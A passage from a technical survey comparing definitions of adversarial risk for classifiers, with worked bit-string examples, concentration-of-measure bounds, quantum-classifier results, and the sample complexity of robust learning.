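Diochnos and colleagues state that all three risks are equal if h is correct on the original instances and no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. They call the second condition "truth proximity".

If h is correct on the original instances, then h(x) = c(x), so prediction-change risk equals corrupted-instance risk, which is why the ground truth has the same value for both in the table. If perturbations never change the true label, then c(x') = c(x), so error-region risk equals corrupted-instance risk, even for an inaccurate h.

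When h makes mistakes, its corrupted-instance errors are the instances it already misclassifies together with those on which the adversary can change its prediction. It follows that

prediction-change risk ≤ corrupted-instance risk ≤ prediction-change risk + ordinary risk.

In the running example, these numbers are 5/16, 6/16 and 8/16. For a classifier with low ordinary risk, the two adversarial risks are nearly the same.

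High accuracy does not limit the gap between error-region risk and corrupted-instance risk in this way. With the parity function as both hypothesis and ground truth, the gap is 1. Either risk can be the larger, as Gourdeau and colleagues note. Suppose D always produced the string 0100. The rule "always negative" would then have a corrupted-instance risk of 0, since the original label is also negative. Its error-region risk would be 1, because the adversary can flip the first bit to get 1100, a string that D never produces and whose true label is positive.

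For images and sound, *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) treats the true label as unchanged by small perturbations and the definitions as equivalent. Whether this holds for a particular perturbation budget has to be tested empirically.

### Monotone conjunctions and the Find-S experiments

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions for every pair of monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings. Write |h| and |c| for the number of variables in each. For a budget of at least one flip,

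prediction-change risk = (1/2^|h|) × [C(|h|, 0) + C(|h|, 1) + … + C(|h|, r)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. A string with i zeros among the variables of h needs i flips before h becomes positive, while a string on which h is positive needs just one flip to become negative. The sum therefore counts the strings with at most r zeros in those positions. The learned h has four variables, so one flip gives (1 + 4)/16.

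Corrupted-instance risk follows the same formula once r is at least w, the number of variables in h that c lacks.

They prove lower bounds on error-region risk. If h and c share m variables and r is at most m/2, this risk is at least the ordinary risk multiplied by C(m, 0) + … + C(m, r). The bound holds because some strings are outside E only because they have at most r zeros among the shared variables, and an adversary can move them into E by flipping those zeros to ones. In the running example, m = 2 and the bound is 3/16 × (1 + 2) = 9/16, slightly below the true value of 10/16.

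If h differs from c at all, the error-region risk is 1 whenever the budget exceeds min(|h|, |c|). The other two risks reach 1 only when the budget is at least |h|. For the learned h, the risks grow as follows.

| Flips allowed | Error-region | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 10/16 | 5/16 | 6/16 |
| 2 | 15/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 |
| 3 | 1 | 15/16 | 15/16 |
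| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The definitions also differ in the robustness they give, meaning the average number of flips an attack needs. For the learned h, robustness is 1.25 flips under the error-region definition, 2.06 under prediction change and 1.81 under the corrupted-instance definition. For the ground truth, it is infinite under the error-region definition, because the ground truth misclassifies no string, and 1.25 under each of the other two. The learned h is therefore more robust than the ground truth under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions.

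The prediction-change robustness of any monotone conjunction h is |h|/2 + 1/2^|h|, however many variables the ground truth c has. Corrupted-instance robustness also grows in proportion to |h|, but error-region robustness grows with the smaller of |h| and |c|. The measures should therefore differ most when a learner returns a long conjunction for a short ground truth, as Find-S tends to do.

In experiments with 100-bit strings, Diochnos and colleagues tested ground truths of 30 sizes, ran training 500 times for each size, and attacked each learned hypothesis on 10,000 fresh random strings. For ground truths of 20 or more variables, where Find-S almost always returns a hypothesis containing all 100 variables, an adversary had to flip about 50 bits on average under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, it had to flip about half as many bits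 as the ground truth has variables, or 10 bits for a ground truth of 20 variables.

The fivefold difference comes from which function's output the adversary has to change. Making the 100-variable hypothesis positive requires turning every zero into a one, which takes about 50 changes for a random string. Making the ground truth positive requires changing only the zeros among its 20 variables, about 10 of them, and the prediction is then wrong because the hypothesis stays negative. A user who looked only at the stability of the predictions would think the classifier is very hard to attack.

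The curves for prediction change and corrupted instances were almost indistinguishable in these experiments. The inequality above explains most of this, because the average ordinary risk was zero for ground truths with up to 8 variables and below 0.0001 for those with 14 or more.

Diochnos and colleagues also tested the Swapping Algorithm, which comes from Leslie Valiant's model of evolution as a form of learning. It repeatedly adds, removes or swaps variables and keeps changes that do not hurt accuracy much. In this experiment it used at most 8 variables, so h was never longer than c. For ground truths of 20 or more variables, all three measures gave nearly the same result, roughly 4 flips. Find-S hypotheses would thus appear more than ten times as robust as the Swapping Algorithm's under prediction change, but about two and a half times as robust under the error-region measure for a ground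 truth of 20 variables.

### What each definition is good for

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it guarantees that the adversary's x' is really misclassified. Under this definition, a perfect hypothesis has zero risk, whatever the adversary's budget. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it because, they argue, an adversary's power should come from making the hypothesis and the ground truth differ.

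The drawback is that computing it requires c(x'), the correct label of an instance that usually appears in no dataset. When there are finitely many instances, a learner could in principle ask someone to label every x' in the ball, but for a 100-bit string and a budget of 10 flips, the ball has about 19 trillion members.

Corrupted-instance risk requires only the label of the original instance and the ability to run h. It also makes sense when labels are random and no function c exists, because one can compare h(x') with the label y that came with x. These practical advantages help explain why so much work on training robust classifiers uses this definition.

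Someone still has to search the ball for an x' that changes the answer. A search can miss such an x', so testing a classifier with attacks gives only a lower bound on its corrupted-instance risk. For some networks, proving that no perturbation changes the answer can give an upper bound. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that when inputs are real numbers, no algorithm can check the ball point by point, and computing either risk requires extra assumptions about the functions.

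The recorded labels also have to be correct. Otherwise the test measures an adversarial version of what Diochnos calls the disagreement rate. If a label is wrong and h is right on the original instance, the test records an error even if no perturbation fools h. With 10 per cent random label noise, the ground truth in the running example would appear to have a corrupted-instance risk of 77.5 per cent instead of 75 per cent.

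Estimating prediction-change risk requires no labels. It does not measure accuracy, since it is zero for every constant function. It is most useful alongside an estimate of the ordinary risk, because the sum of the two is an upper bound on the corrupted-instance risk.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues, one reviewer objected that error-region risk differs from earlier definitions only when a small change alters the correct class, whereas research on adversarial examples typically concerns changes that preserve it. The objection is right about corrupted-instance risk, but error-region risk can also differ from prediction-change risk because h was already wrong on the original instance.

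The same reviewer noted that adversarial risk can seem lower than ordinary risk when labels are random. Suppose the papayas have a Bayes error of 15 per cent and c is the Bayes classifier. Used as a hypothesis, c has an error-region risk of 0 at every budget, yet it disagrees with 15 per cent of fresh labels even with no adversary present. Strictly speaking, the 15 per cent is a disagreement rate, not a risk. But the reviewer has a practical point, since a user cannot learn from the error-region risk how often the classifier's answers will turn out wrong under attack. With random labels, corrupted-instance risk is never below the Bayes error. Another reviewer considered the error-region measure more appropriate because it compares predictions with the ground truth.

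Gourdeau's thesis recommends the corrupted-instance definition for problems where a margin separates the classes, as it generally does for photographs of boats and dogs, and the error-region definition where many instances lie close to the true boundary. If the budget is large enough for the adversary to turn any string into any other, only a constant function can have a corrupted-instance risk below 1, and only a hypothesis identical to c can have an error-region risk below 1. A high corrupted-instance risk is therefore good evidence of a fault in the classifier only at budgets too small to change the true label.

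### A stricter definition

Another definition, from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), counts a perturbation of x to x' as adversarial only if h is correct on x, x' has the same true label as x, and h is wrong on x'. The paper defines the true label by a reference classifier, which for images would be human vision. Because h must be correct on x, this risk measures only the errors that the adversary adds.

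In the running example, only 1111 counts toward the strict adversarial risk of the learned h, because flipping its third or fourth bit makes h negative while the true label stays positive. This risk is therefore 1/16. It is 0 for the ground truth, but also for "always negative", so it has to be combined with the ordinary risk.

Suggala and colleagues combine them by minimising

ordinary risk + λ × strict adversarial risk,

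where the weight λ is at least zero. If the reference classifier is Bayes-optimal, every minimiser is Bayes-optimal too. The proof for the 0-1 loss is short. The reference classifier has the lowest possible ordinary risk, and its strict adversarial risk is zero, so it minimises both terms at once. Any other minimiser must match it on the sum and hence on ordinary risk. On this definition, accuracy and robustness do not conflict, provided that the learner may choose any function.

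They can conflict if one drops the requirement that the true label stay the same. The adversarial term then becomes corrupted-instance risk minus ordinary risk. For the three hypotheses in the running example, the sums are:

- ground truth: 12λ/16
- learned h: (3 + 3λ)/16
- always negative: 4/16

The ground truth is best when λ is below 1/3, all three are equal at 1/3, and "always negative" is best above 1/3. Suggala and colleagues prove more generally that, when λ is large enough, the minimisers are no longer Bayes-optimal unless some Bayes-optimal rule satisfies a margin condition, meaning that its output almost never changes within the budget.

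One experiment tested the margin condition on artificial data. The points came from two squares, each at a distance of 1 from the line midway between them, and each point's label matched its square 70 per cent of the time. Linear classifiers were trained on 100,000 points with different perturbation budgets. For budgets up to 1, the error rate on unperturbed points stayed at 30 per cent, the best possible value. For larger budgets, the error rate could rise when λ was large.

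Adversarial examples still exist under the strict definition. Suggala and colleagues describe data in which only k of d features carry information about the label. A linear classifier weights those k features correctly but also puts tiny weights on the d − k irrelevant ones. Its ordinary error rate can be within 2 percentage points of the best possible. Because there are so many irrelevant features, an adversary can change the classifier's score by a large amount by shifting each of them slightly in the harmful direction. The true label stays the same because it does not depend on those features, and the strict adversarial risk is at least 95 per cent.

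Like error-region risk, the strict version requires labels for perturbed instances. It also leaves out cases where the true label changes but h's prediction does not, which made up six of the ten error-region strings in the running example. If a small change in a scan turns a healthy case into a sick one and a medical classifier misses it, the miss is not an error under the strict definition.

Diochnos and colleagues describe the strict condition slightly differently, requiring h(x') to differ from both c(x) and c(x'). This condition also covers the instances that h misclassifies before any change, so the two versions can agree only after subtracting the ordinary risk. In the running example, that gives 4/16 − 3/16 = 1/16, as before. With two labels, the versions always agree after the subtraction, because c(x) and c(x') must both be the opposite of h(x') and therefore equal. With more labels,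 they can differ. If the adversary turns a cat into a dog and h outputs "horse", the output differs from both true labels even though the true label has changed.

### Adversaries with limited computing power

All of these definitions require only that a suitable x' exist, but finding one may be much harder. Garg and colleagues therefore define adversarial risk through a game in which an adversary receives a labelled instance and must produce an x' within the budget. Their definition uses the corrupted-instance condition and allows a limit on the adversary's computation.

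The classifier may also output a special symbol that means "tampered with". An adversary who triggers the symbol by changing x has failed. Outputting the symbol for an unaltered instance counts as an ordinary error, because otherwise a classifier could make its adversarial risk lower than its ordinary risk by rejecting everything.

The main construction starts from any classifier that is vulnerable to small changes and attaches a digital signature to each instance. The new classifier checks the signature and reports tampering if it does not match. To change an instance unnoticed, an adversary must forge a signature, which is infeasible for an efficient algorithm under standard cryptographic assumptions. An adversary with unlimited computing power can find one by trying every possibility. The risk against efficient adversaries therefore stays close to the ordinary risk, although adversarial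 examples exist for many more instances. In a second construction, where the classifier must always give a label, the risk is almost zero against efficient adversaries and about 1/2 against unlimited ones.

These specially built problems prove that adversarial examples can exist even when an attacker cannot find them. Whether anything similar works for image classification is an open question.

### When the risk is undefined

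When inputs are continuous, probability theory assigns probabilities only to "measurable" sets, whereas every set has a probability if there are finitely many instances. The usual choice of measurable sets is the Borel sets, which one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. An expansion is a union of balls, one around each point of the original set, and there may be uncountably many balls. Pydi and Jog show that for every positive budget, some Borel set has an expansion that is not Borel. If a classifier is positive on exactly that Borel set, the usual formula for corrupted-instance risk is undefined. They say that ignoring this problem has led to incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions in some theoretical work.

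One remedy is to extend probability distributions from the Borel sets to a larger family, the universally measurable sets. Every distribution has a standard extension to this family, which always contains the expansion of a Borel set. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) also works with this family, because its proofs repeatedly expand and shrink sets, and the resulting sets must remain measurable. The same remedy covers error-region risk, since the misclassified set is Borel whenever h and c are Borel functions.

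Another remedy is to use the "closed" expansion, which is always a Borel set. It adds the points from which an adversary could reach the original set by exceeding the budget r by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, if the set is the interval from 0 to 1, including 1 but not 0, the closed expansion adds the point −r. Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space the added points have probability zero if the data for each class have a probability density, so the risk is unchanged.

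The adversary in the corrupted-instance definition can be modelled as a fixed rule for moving each instance, a random rule, or a shift of the whole distribution that moves no probability farther than r. Under mild conditions, all three give the same risk.

The measurability problem rarely arises for classifiers used in practice. If a network computes a continuous score and classifies an input as positive when the score is above zero, the positive region is open and the negative region is closed. In Euclidean space, the expansions of both regions are Borel sets.

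## How a small misclassified set gives a large adversarial risk

A classifier that misclassifies 1 per cent of random inputs can be vulnerable on almost all of them. Its error-region risk is D(E_r), the probability of the expanded misclassified set, so the risk depends on how quickly that set grows with the budget r. Many distributions over inputs with a large number of features have a property called concentration of measure, which means that every set grows quickly, whatever its shape.

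### The concentration function

Tossing a fair coin 10,000 times gives a string of bits, with 1 for heads. The number of heads averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Let A be the set of strings with at most 5,000 heads, which contains slightly more than half of all strings. About 99 per cent of strings have at most 5,117 heads, and flipping at most 117 bits turns any of these into a member of A. By comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 places.

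Other sets could expand more slowly than A. The concentration function α(r) describes the worst case:

α(r) = 1 − inf D(A_r), where A ranges over all sets with D(A) ≥ 1/2.

The infimum, "inf", is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum when there are finitely many instances. The quantity α(r) is the largest probability that can remain outside a set of probability at least 1/2 after the set expands by r. A distribution is concentrated if α(r) is close to zero for budgets r much smaller than the typical distance between two instances.

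Many standard distributions are concentrated. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, work mainly with normal Lévy families, for which

α(r) ≤ k₁e^(−k₂r²n),

where n is the number of dimensions, k₁ and k₂ are constants, and distances are scaled so that a typical instance has size about 1. A budget of order 1/√n is then enough to make α small. These families include uniformly random points on a sphere, Gaussian (bell-curve) data, random bit strings and random permutations.

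### Expanding the misclassified set twice

Mahloujifar and colleagues get from a small risk to a large adversarial risk in two steps:

1. Choose a budget r₁ for which α(r₁) is smaller than the risk D(E). Expanding E by r₁ then gives a set with probability above 1/2. If it did not, the instances outside the expansion would form a set S with probability at least 1/2. Expanding S by r₁ would leave at most α(r₁) uncovered, which is less than D(E), so the expanded S would contain some member of E. Some instance in S would then lie within r₁ of E. But S contains no such instance, by definition.
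2. Expand by a further r₂. The set from step 1 has more than half the probability, so this expansion leaves at most α(r₂) uncovered.

With a total budget of r₁ + r₂, the error-region risk is therefore at least 1 − α(r₂).

The proof uses only one fact about h and c, the probability of the set on which they differ. It does not depend on the hypothesis class, the training procedure or the fit to the training set. The risk must be above zero, because expanding an empty set leaves it empty.

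In the running example, the set of eight strings that expands least consists of 0000, its four neighbours, and 1100, 1010 and 1001. One flip from this set reaches every string except 0111 and 1111, so α(1) = 2/16. Two flips reach every string, so α(2) = 0. The learned h has risk 3/16, which is more than α(1), so the argument applies with r₁ = 1.

| Flips allowed | What the argument guarantees | Actual error-region risk |
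|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 3/16 |
| 1 | more than 8/16 | 10/16 |
| 2 | at least 14/16 | 15/16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The learned h has as low an error-region risk under bit flips as any hypothesis with three errors, because its misclassified set, 1100 and two of its neighbours, expands as slowly as any set of three strings. The hypothesis that errs on 0001, 0110 and 1100 has the same risk, but a single flip raises its error-region risk to 13/16.

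### Random bit strings

For uniformly random strings of n bits, Harper proved that the sets that expand least are Hamming balls, which contain every string within a certain number of bit flips of some centre. Diochnos and colleagues use this to bound the error-region risk of any classifier on such strings. A misclassified set with probability μ expands at least as much as a ball with the same probability, whose expansion can be calculated.

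When n is large, the number of flips that raises the risk from μ to μ' is at most about

r = (√n/2) × [Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ)],

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 1.17√n flips, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. The formula gives these approximate budgets for other starting risks:

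| Risk before the attack | Flips to reach 50% | Flips to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 117 | 233 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 186 | 303 |
| 1 in a million | 238 | 354 |

Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only about doubles the number of flips needed to reach an adversarial risk of 50 per cent. The share of the input that the adversary must change falls as inputs get longer. If the initial risk is 1 per cent, the adversary needs 1.17√n flips, which is about 12 per cent of a 100-bit string but only 0.12 per cent of a million-bit one.

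Diochnos and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that holds for every n, with 1.52√n flips instead of 1.17√n. For large n, an adversary who can vary the number of flips between strings can make the classifier wrong on every string with an average of 1.17√n flips.

Random noise does not raise the error rate as an adversary does. Suppose h is wrong exactly on the strings of 10,000 bits that have at most 4,883 ones, which is about 1 per cent of them. An adversary can make h misclassify a typical string, with 5,000 ones, by turning 117 of the ones into zeros. But flipping 117 bits at random turns a uniformly random string into another uniformly random string, so the error rate stays at about 1 per cent, and a test with random noise would not detect the adversarial risk.

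### Independent features and training sets

The bits need not be fair coins. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply an inequality of Talagrand's to any instance made of n independent features, whatever the distribution of each. If the adversary may change r of them, the error-region risk is at least

1 − e^(−r²/n)/μ.

With 10,000 features and a risk of 1 per cent, 231 changes are enough to bring the adversarial risk to 50 per cent, and 304 are enough to bring it to 99 per cent. The figure of 231 is about twice the 117 for fair bits because this bound covers many more distributions.

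A training set is also a list of independent draws, so the same inequality applies to an adversary who alters training data. Let the "features" be 10,000 training examples, and let the bad set contain every training set from which a deterministic learner produces a poor hypothesis. If a random training set is bad with probability 1 per cent, an adversary who replaces at most 304 examples with other correctly labelled ones can make the learner produce a poor hypothesis with probability 99 per cent. However, the adversary must see the whole training set before choosing the replacements, and the theorem gives no efficient way to find them.

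### Points on two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a classifier that must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Among sets of equal area on a sphere, caps, the pieces that a flat cut slices off, expand least. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's area is close to its equator, so even a cap with 1 per cent of the area extends nearly to the equator and is close to most points.

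If a classifier has risk μ on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. For a risk of 1 per cent in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

In the main experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere, so its risk on each is at most about 3 in 10 million, with 95 per cent confidence. They then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, which kept the true label the same. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

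They also trained 60 networks with three different architectures and training sets of various sizes. Whenever a network made enough errors for them to estimate its risk, the average distance to an error was close to the largest that the geometry permits at that risk. The distance could therefore increase much only if the networks made far fewer errors.

One of the architectures can solve the problem perfectly. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and 500 numbers determine its shape. With unlimited training data, all 500 ended up in the range that a perfect classifier needs, and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 were out of range, but the network made no errors on 20 million test points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. The deviations cancel out for a random point, but an adversary can move the point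 in a direction where they do not. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, the formula gives an average distance of only about 0.4 to the nearest error.

The dimension also matters. When the two-hidden-layer network was trained on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, though this does not prove that none exist.

### Quantum classifiers

The state of n qubits, the basic units of quantum information, is a vector with d = 2ⁿ components, so each added qubit doubles the dimension. Liu and Wittek represent each input by a unitary matrix that prepares the state from a fixed starting state. They draw the matrix uniformly at random from SU(d), the group of d × d unitary matrices with determinant 1. The distance between two matrices is the Hilbert-Schmidt distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared absolute differences between their entries.

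In this space α(r) is at most √2·e^(−r²d/4). From the two-step argument, Liu and Wittek conclude that the adversarial risk can stay at or below R only if the budget ε satisfies

ε² < (4/d) ln[2/(μ(1 − R))].

Gong and Deng extend this to k classifiers. They define the universal adversarial risk as the probability that an input lies within ε of every classifier's misclassified set. If μ is the smallest of the k risks, they state that the universal adversarial risk is at least R whenever

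ε² ≥ (4/d) ln[2k/(μ(1 − R))].

If at most a fraction (1 − R)/k of inputs is out of the adversary's reach for each of k classifiers, then at most a fraction 1 − R is out of reach for at least one of them. With k = 8 and R = 0.5, the adversary must therefore reach at least 93.75 per cent of inputs for each classifier.

For ten qubits, d is 1,024. With μ = 0.01 and R = 0.5, the formula gives ε = 0.153 for one classifier and 0.178 for eight. The largest possible distance between two of these matrices is 2√d = 64, and two random ones are about 45 apart.

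However, the proof underestimates the total budget, because it adds the squares of the budgets for the two expansions instead of the budgets themselves. The error comes from a theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues on which both quantum papers rely. It doesn't affect the result for one classifier and R = 0.5, because the first expansion already reaches one half with a budget of 0.139. For eight classifiers, adding the budgets correctly gives 0.25 instead of 0.178, and for a thousand it gives about 0.32. The main conclusion still holds, because the budget still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and grows only slowly with k.

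The comparison with 64 also makes these perturbations look smaller than they are. A change of 0.15 in the matrix can move the state vector by up to 0.15, and two state vectors are at most 2 apart. Applying Gilmer and colleagues' formula directly to the state, a random unit vector with 2,048 real coordinates, gives an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.05. That is still small, but it is 2.5 per cent of the maximum distance, whereas 0.15 is only about a quarter of 1 per cent of 64.

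### Fooling several classifiers with one input

Gong and Deng's definition only requires each of the k classifiers to have some misclassified input within reach, and that input may differ between classifiers. A single input can fool all k classifiers only if it belongs to all k misclassified sets. When these sets have a common intersection, the result for one classifier applies to it, with the intersection's probability in place of μ.

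Gong and Deng searched in simulations for single inputs that fool several classifiers. They used two quantum versions of convolutional networks and six layered circuits with depths from five to ten. One task was to distinguish handwritten digits, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels so that each image fits into eight qubits. Altered images of a 1 and a 9 fooled all eight classifiers, though a person can still read them easily. The altered and original states had a fidelity of about 96 per cent, where 100 per cent means identical states.

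The other task was the magnet problem described earlier. All eight classifiers misclassified five of 100 unaltered test states, which suggests that their misclassified sets overlap. Gong and Deng then attacked three groups of three classifiers. At an attack strength of 0.18, they could make every classifier in a group misclassify about 37 per cent of the test states. The attack succeeded less often when the adversary knew the details of only one of the three classifiers.

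Another of their theorems concerns an adversary who must apply the same unitary operation to every input. Such an operation leaves the uniform distribution, and therefore the risk, unchanged, just as random flips do for bit strings. Under this distribution, the adversary gains only by choosing a different change for each input. But the magnet states are not uniformly distributed, and applying a single operation to them reduced one classifier's accuracy to about 50 per cent.

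Gong and Deng assume that h matches c on the training set, but they use this assumption only in their lower bound on average risk, which they base on a quantum no-free-lunch theorem. The bound cannot be right as stated, because it tends to 1 as d grows even with two labels, when random guessing would be wrong only half the time.

### Inputs that are less concentrated

Nonzero risk is a mild condition for a learned classifier, but the condition on the distribution is much more restrictive. Suppose the instances form two equally likely clusters that are far apart. One cluster has half the probability, and expanding it covers no more instances until the budget is large enough to cross the gap. Until then, α(r) stays at 1/2, and the argument gives no guarantee for a risk below 1/2.

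Gaussian data show what the relevant scale is. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, start from a classical inequality for data whose coordinates are independent and have standard deviation 1:

D(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(D(E)) + r),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, achieve equality. A budget of 2.33 takes the risk from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and the number of dimensions appears nowhere in the formula. High dimension matters because it makes the inputs longer. A typical point has length √n, so 2.33 is small compared with a point in 10,000 dimensions, whose length is about 100.

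If the data vary more in some directions than in others, a misclassified set can lie at the far end of the direction with the largest spread. For Euclidean distance, one divides the budget r by the largest standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 10, a budget of 2.33 could raise a risk of 1 per cent to as little as 1.8 per cent. High-dimensional data that vary mainly in a few directions can therefore be much less concentrated than points on a sphere.

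Gong and Deng acknowledge that the legitimate inputs for a task may occupy only a tiny part of the space. Their magnet states are an extreme case because they differ only in the strength of one magnetic field, and so lie along a curve in a space of many dimensions. The theorem about uniformly random states does not apply to them, so it cannot explain the successful attacks on them.

Liao, Convy and colleagues made this objection to the quantum results in 2020. They modeled realistic data as states that a smooth process generates from Gaussian random numbers. Concentration still has some effect on these states, because a small change to the random numbers produces a small change in the state. But Liao, Convy and colleagues found that robustness for these states falls only polynomially with the number of qubits, rather than exponentially as it does for uniformly random states.

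### Measuring concentration in images

Nobody knows the distribution of natural images, so researchers have to estimate its concentration from samples. Gilmer and colleagues made a first attempt with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They constructed a half-space that contains 1 per cent of the images and is, on average, 6.59 away from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7 per cent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The network fell far short of what is possible on MNIST, unlike the networks on the spheres, which came close to the geometric limit.

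Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a more systematic way to look for a set that contains at least a given share of the images and expands as little as possible. Any such set limits how much adversarial risk concentration can explain. If a set with 5 per cent of the images expands to only 18 per cent, the geometry of the data does not force a classifier with a 5 per cent risk to have an adversarial risk above 18 per cent.

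The search cannot cover every possible set, so it is limited to sets defined by boxes or balls. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, the search finds dense clusters of training images, puts a box around each cluster, and treats everything outside the boxes as misclassified. For Euclidean distance, it uses unions of balls instead. The set and its expansion are then measured on test images, because a set with too many boxes fits the training images too closely. With enough boxes or balls and enough data, the lowest possible expansion among these sets approaches the true minimum, although the search may not find it.

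The table compares the sets they found with published classifiers that researchers had trained to resist attacks.

| Images and budget | Classifier: risk | Classifier: adversarial risk | Set found: risk | Set found: adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

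In the first row, the classifier's adversarial risk is close to that of the best set the search found. Concentration explains about a tenth of the classifier's adversarial risk in the second row and a little over half in the third. The classifiers' figures come from attacks that check the prediction against the original label, so the comparison assumes that the attacks' small changes to the input do not alter the true label.

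Prescott and colleagues found much better sets by searching among half-spaces, which are optimal for some Gaussian distributions and have an exact formula for their distance from an image. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it had seemed that a classifier with a risk of at least 5 per cent could still be correct under attack on about 82 per cent of images. The half-spaces raised this figure to above 93 per cent, so concentration forces an adversarial risk of at most about 7 per cent at that budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* reaches a similar conclusion in 2026, calling the sphere bound a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

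These searches ignore the labels, so the sets they find may be unlike the errors of any sensible classifier. For example, a half-space might include many clear pictures of cats just because they are unusually bright. Xiao Zhang and David Evans refined the search in 2021 by using people's votes on what each CIFAR-10 image shows. An image has high label uncertainty if the votes are divided or favour a label other than the recorded one. Zhang and Evans found that the errors of leading models have much higher label uncertainty than random sets of images, and they restricted the search to sets that also have high label uncertainty. This restriction can only raise the lowest possible adversarial risk, so geometry may explain more of the vulnerability.

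Finding a set that expands slowly also does not show how to learn a classifier that errs only on that set. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether better training could close the gap on CIFAR-10 or whether something other than concentration prevents it. One possible obstacle is the amount of training data, because finding a robust classifier, even if one exists, may take far more examples than finding an accurate one.

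## How many examples robust learning needs

The number of examples needed depends on which adversarial risk the learner must keep low. No reasonable number of random examples is enough to keep error-region risk low under an arbitrary distribution, even for very simple classes. Two papers from 2026 prove that robust learning under corrupted-instance risk needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

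### The dictator example

A dictator is a function that outputs one bit of its input. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every instance drawn from D, the other bits are random, and the ground truth is either the dictator x₁ or x₂. Whichever is the ground truth, both dictators fit every training set and have zero risk.

If an adversary flips the first bit of an instance, x₁ and x₂ differ, so the two dictators disagree. Any hypothesis h gives the altered string a single label, which is wrong for one of the two possible ground truths. The error-region risks of h against the two dictators therefore add up to at least 1. If a coin toss picks the ground truth, the training set contains no information about the toss, so the learner's expected error-region risk is at least 1/2, however much data or computing power it has.

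Gourdeau and colleagues use this example to separate robust learning from ordinary learning. The labels are correct, the hypothesis matches the ground truth on the training set, and its risk is zero. The concentration argument does not cover this case because it applies only when the misclassified set has positive probability.

They also prove a general version. A class is trivial if it has only one function, or two functions that differ on every instance. For any nontrivial class on n-bit strings, no learner can guarantee a low error-region risk for every distribution from a polynomial number of examples (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, 1/ε and 1/δ). This holds even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

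For the proof, take two functions in the class that agree on one string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second, one bit at a time, some flip must turn agreement into disagreement. Let z be the string just before that flip. The distribution sets each bit that either function uses to its value in z with probability 1 − η, where η is tiny. Almost every example then matches z on those bits, so the functions agree on it, but an adversary needs only one flip to reach a string where they differ. With 100 relevant bits and η of one in a billion, the probability that a million examples all match z on those bits is about 90 per cent.

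### Conjunctions under the uniform distribution

Gourdeau concedes in the thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that this distribution is quite unnatural. But a similar problem arises for monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings once the adversary can flip enough bits.

Suppose the ground truth is one of two conjunctions of 40 variables each, with no variable in common. Each conjunction labels a random string positive with a probability of about one in a trillion, so a million training examples will almost certainly all be negative, whichever conjunction is the ground truth. This hardly matters for ordinary learning, because the rule "always negative" has a risk of about one in a trillion.

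It does matter if an adversary can flip 20 bits. At least half of all strings have 20 or more ones among the first conjunction's 40 variables, and the adversary can make that conjunction positive by flipping the remaining zeros, of which there are at most 20. The second conjunction almost always stays negative. So from at least about half of all strings, the adversary can reach a string on which the two functions disagree. By the dictator argument, the learner's expected error-region risk is then at least about 1/4.

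Ruling out every polynomial sample size requires the length of the conjunctions and the adversary's budget to grow faster than log n. The thesis gives a sharper bound: the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 2^r for a budget of r flips. This bound also applies to any larger class that contains the conjunctions, such as linear classifiers. For strings of 10,000 bits, log₂ n is about 13, far fewer flips than the 117 in the concentration argument.

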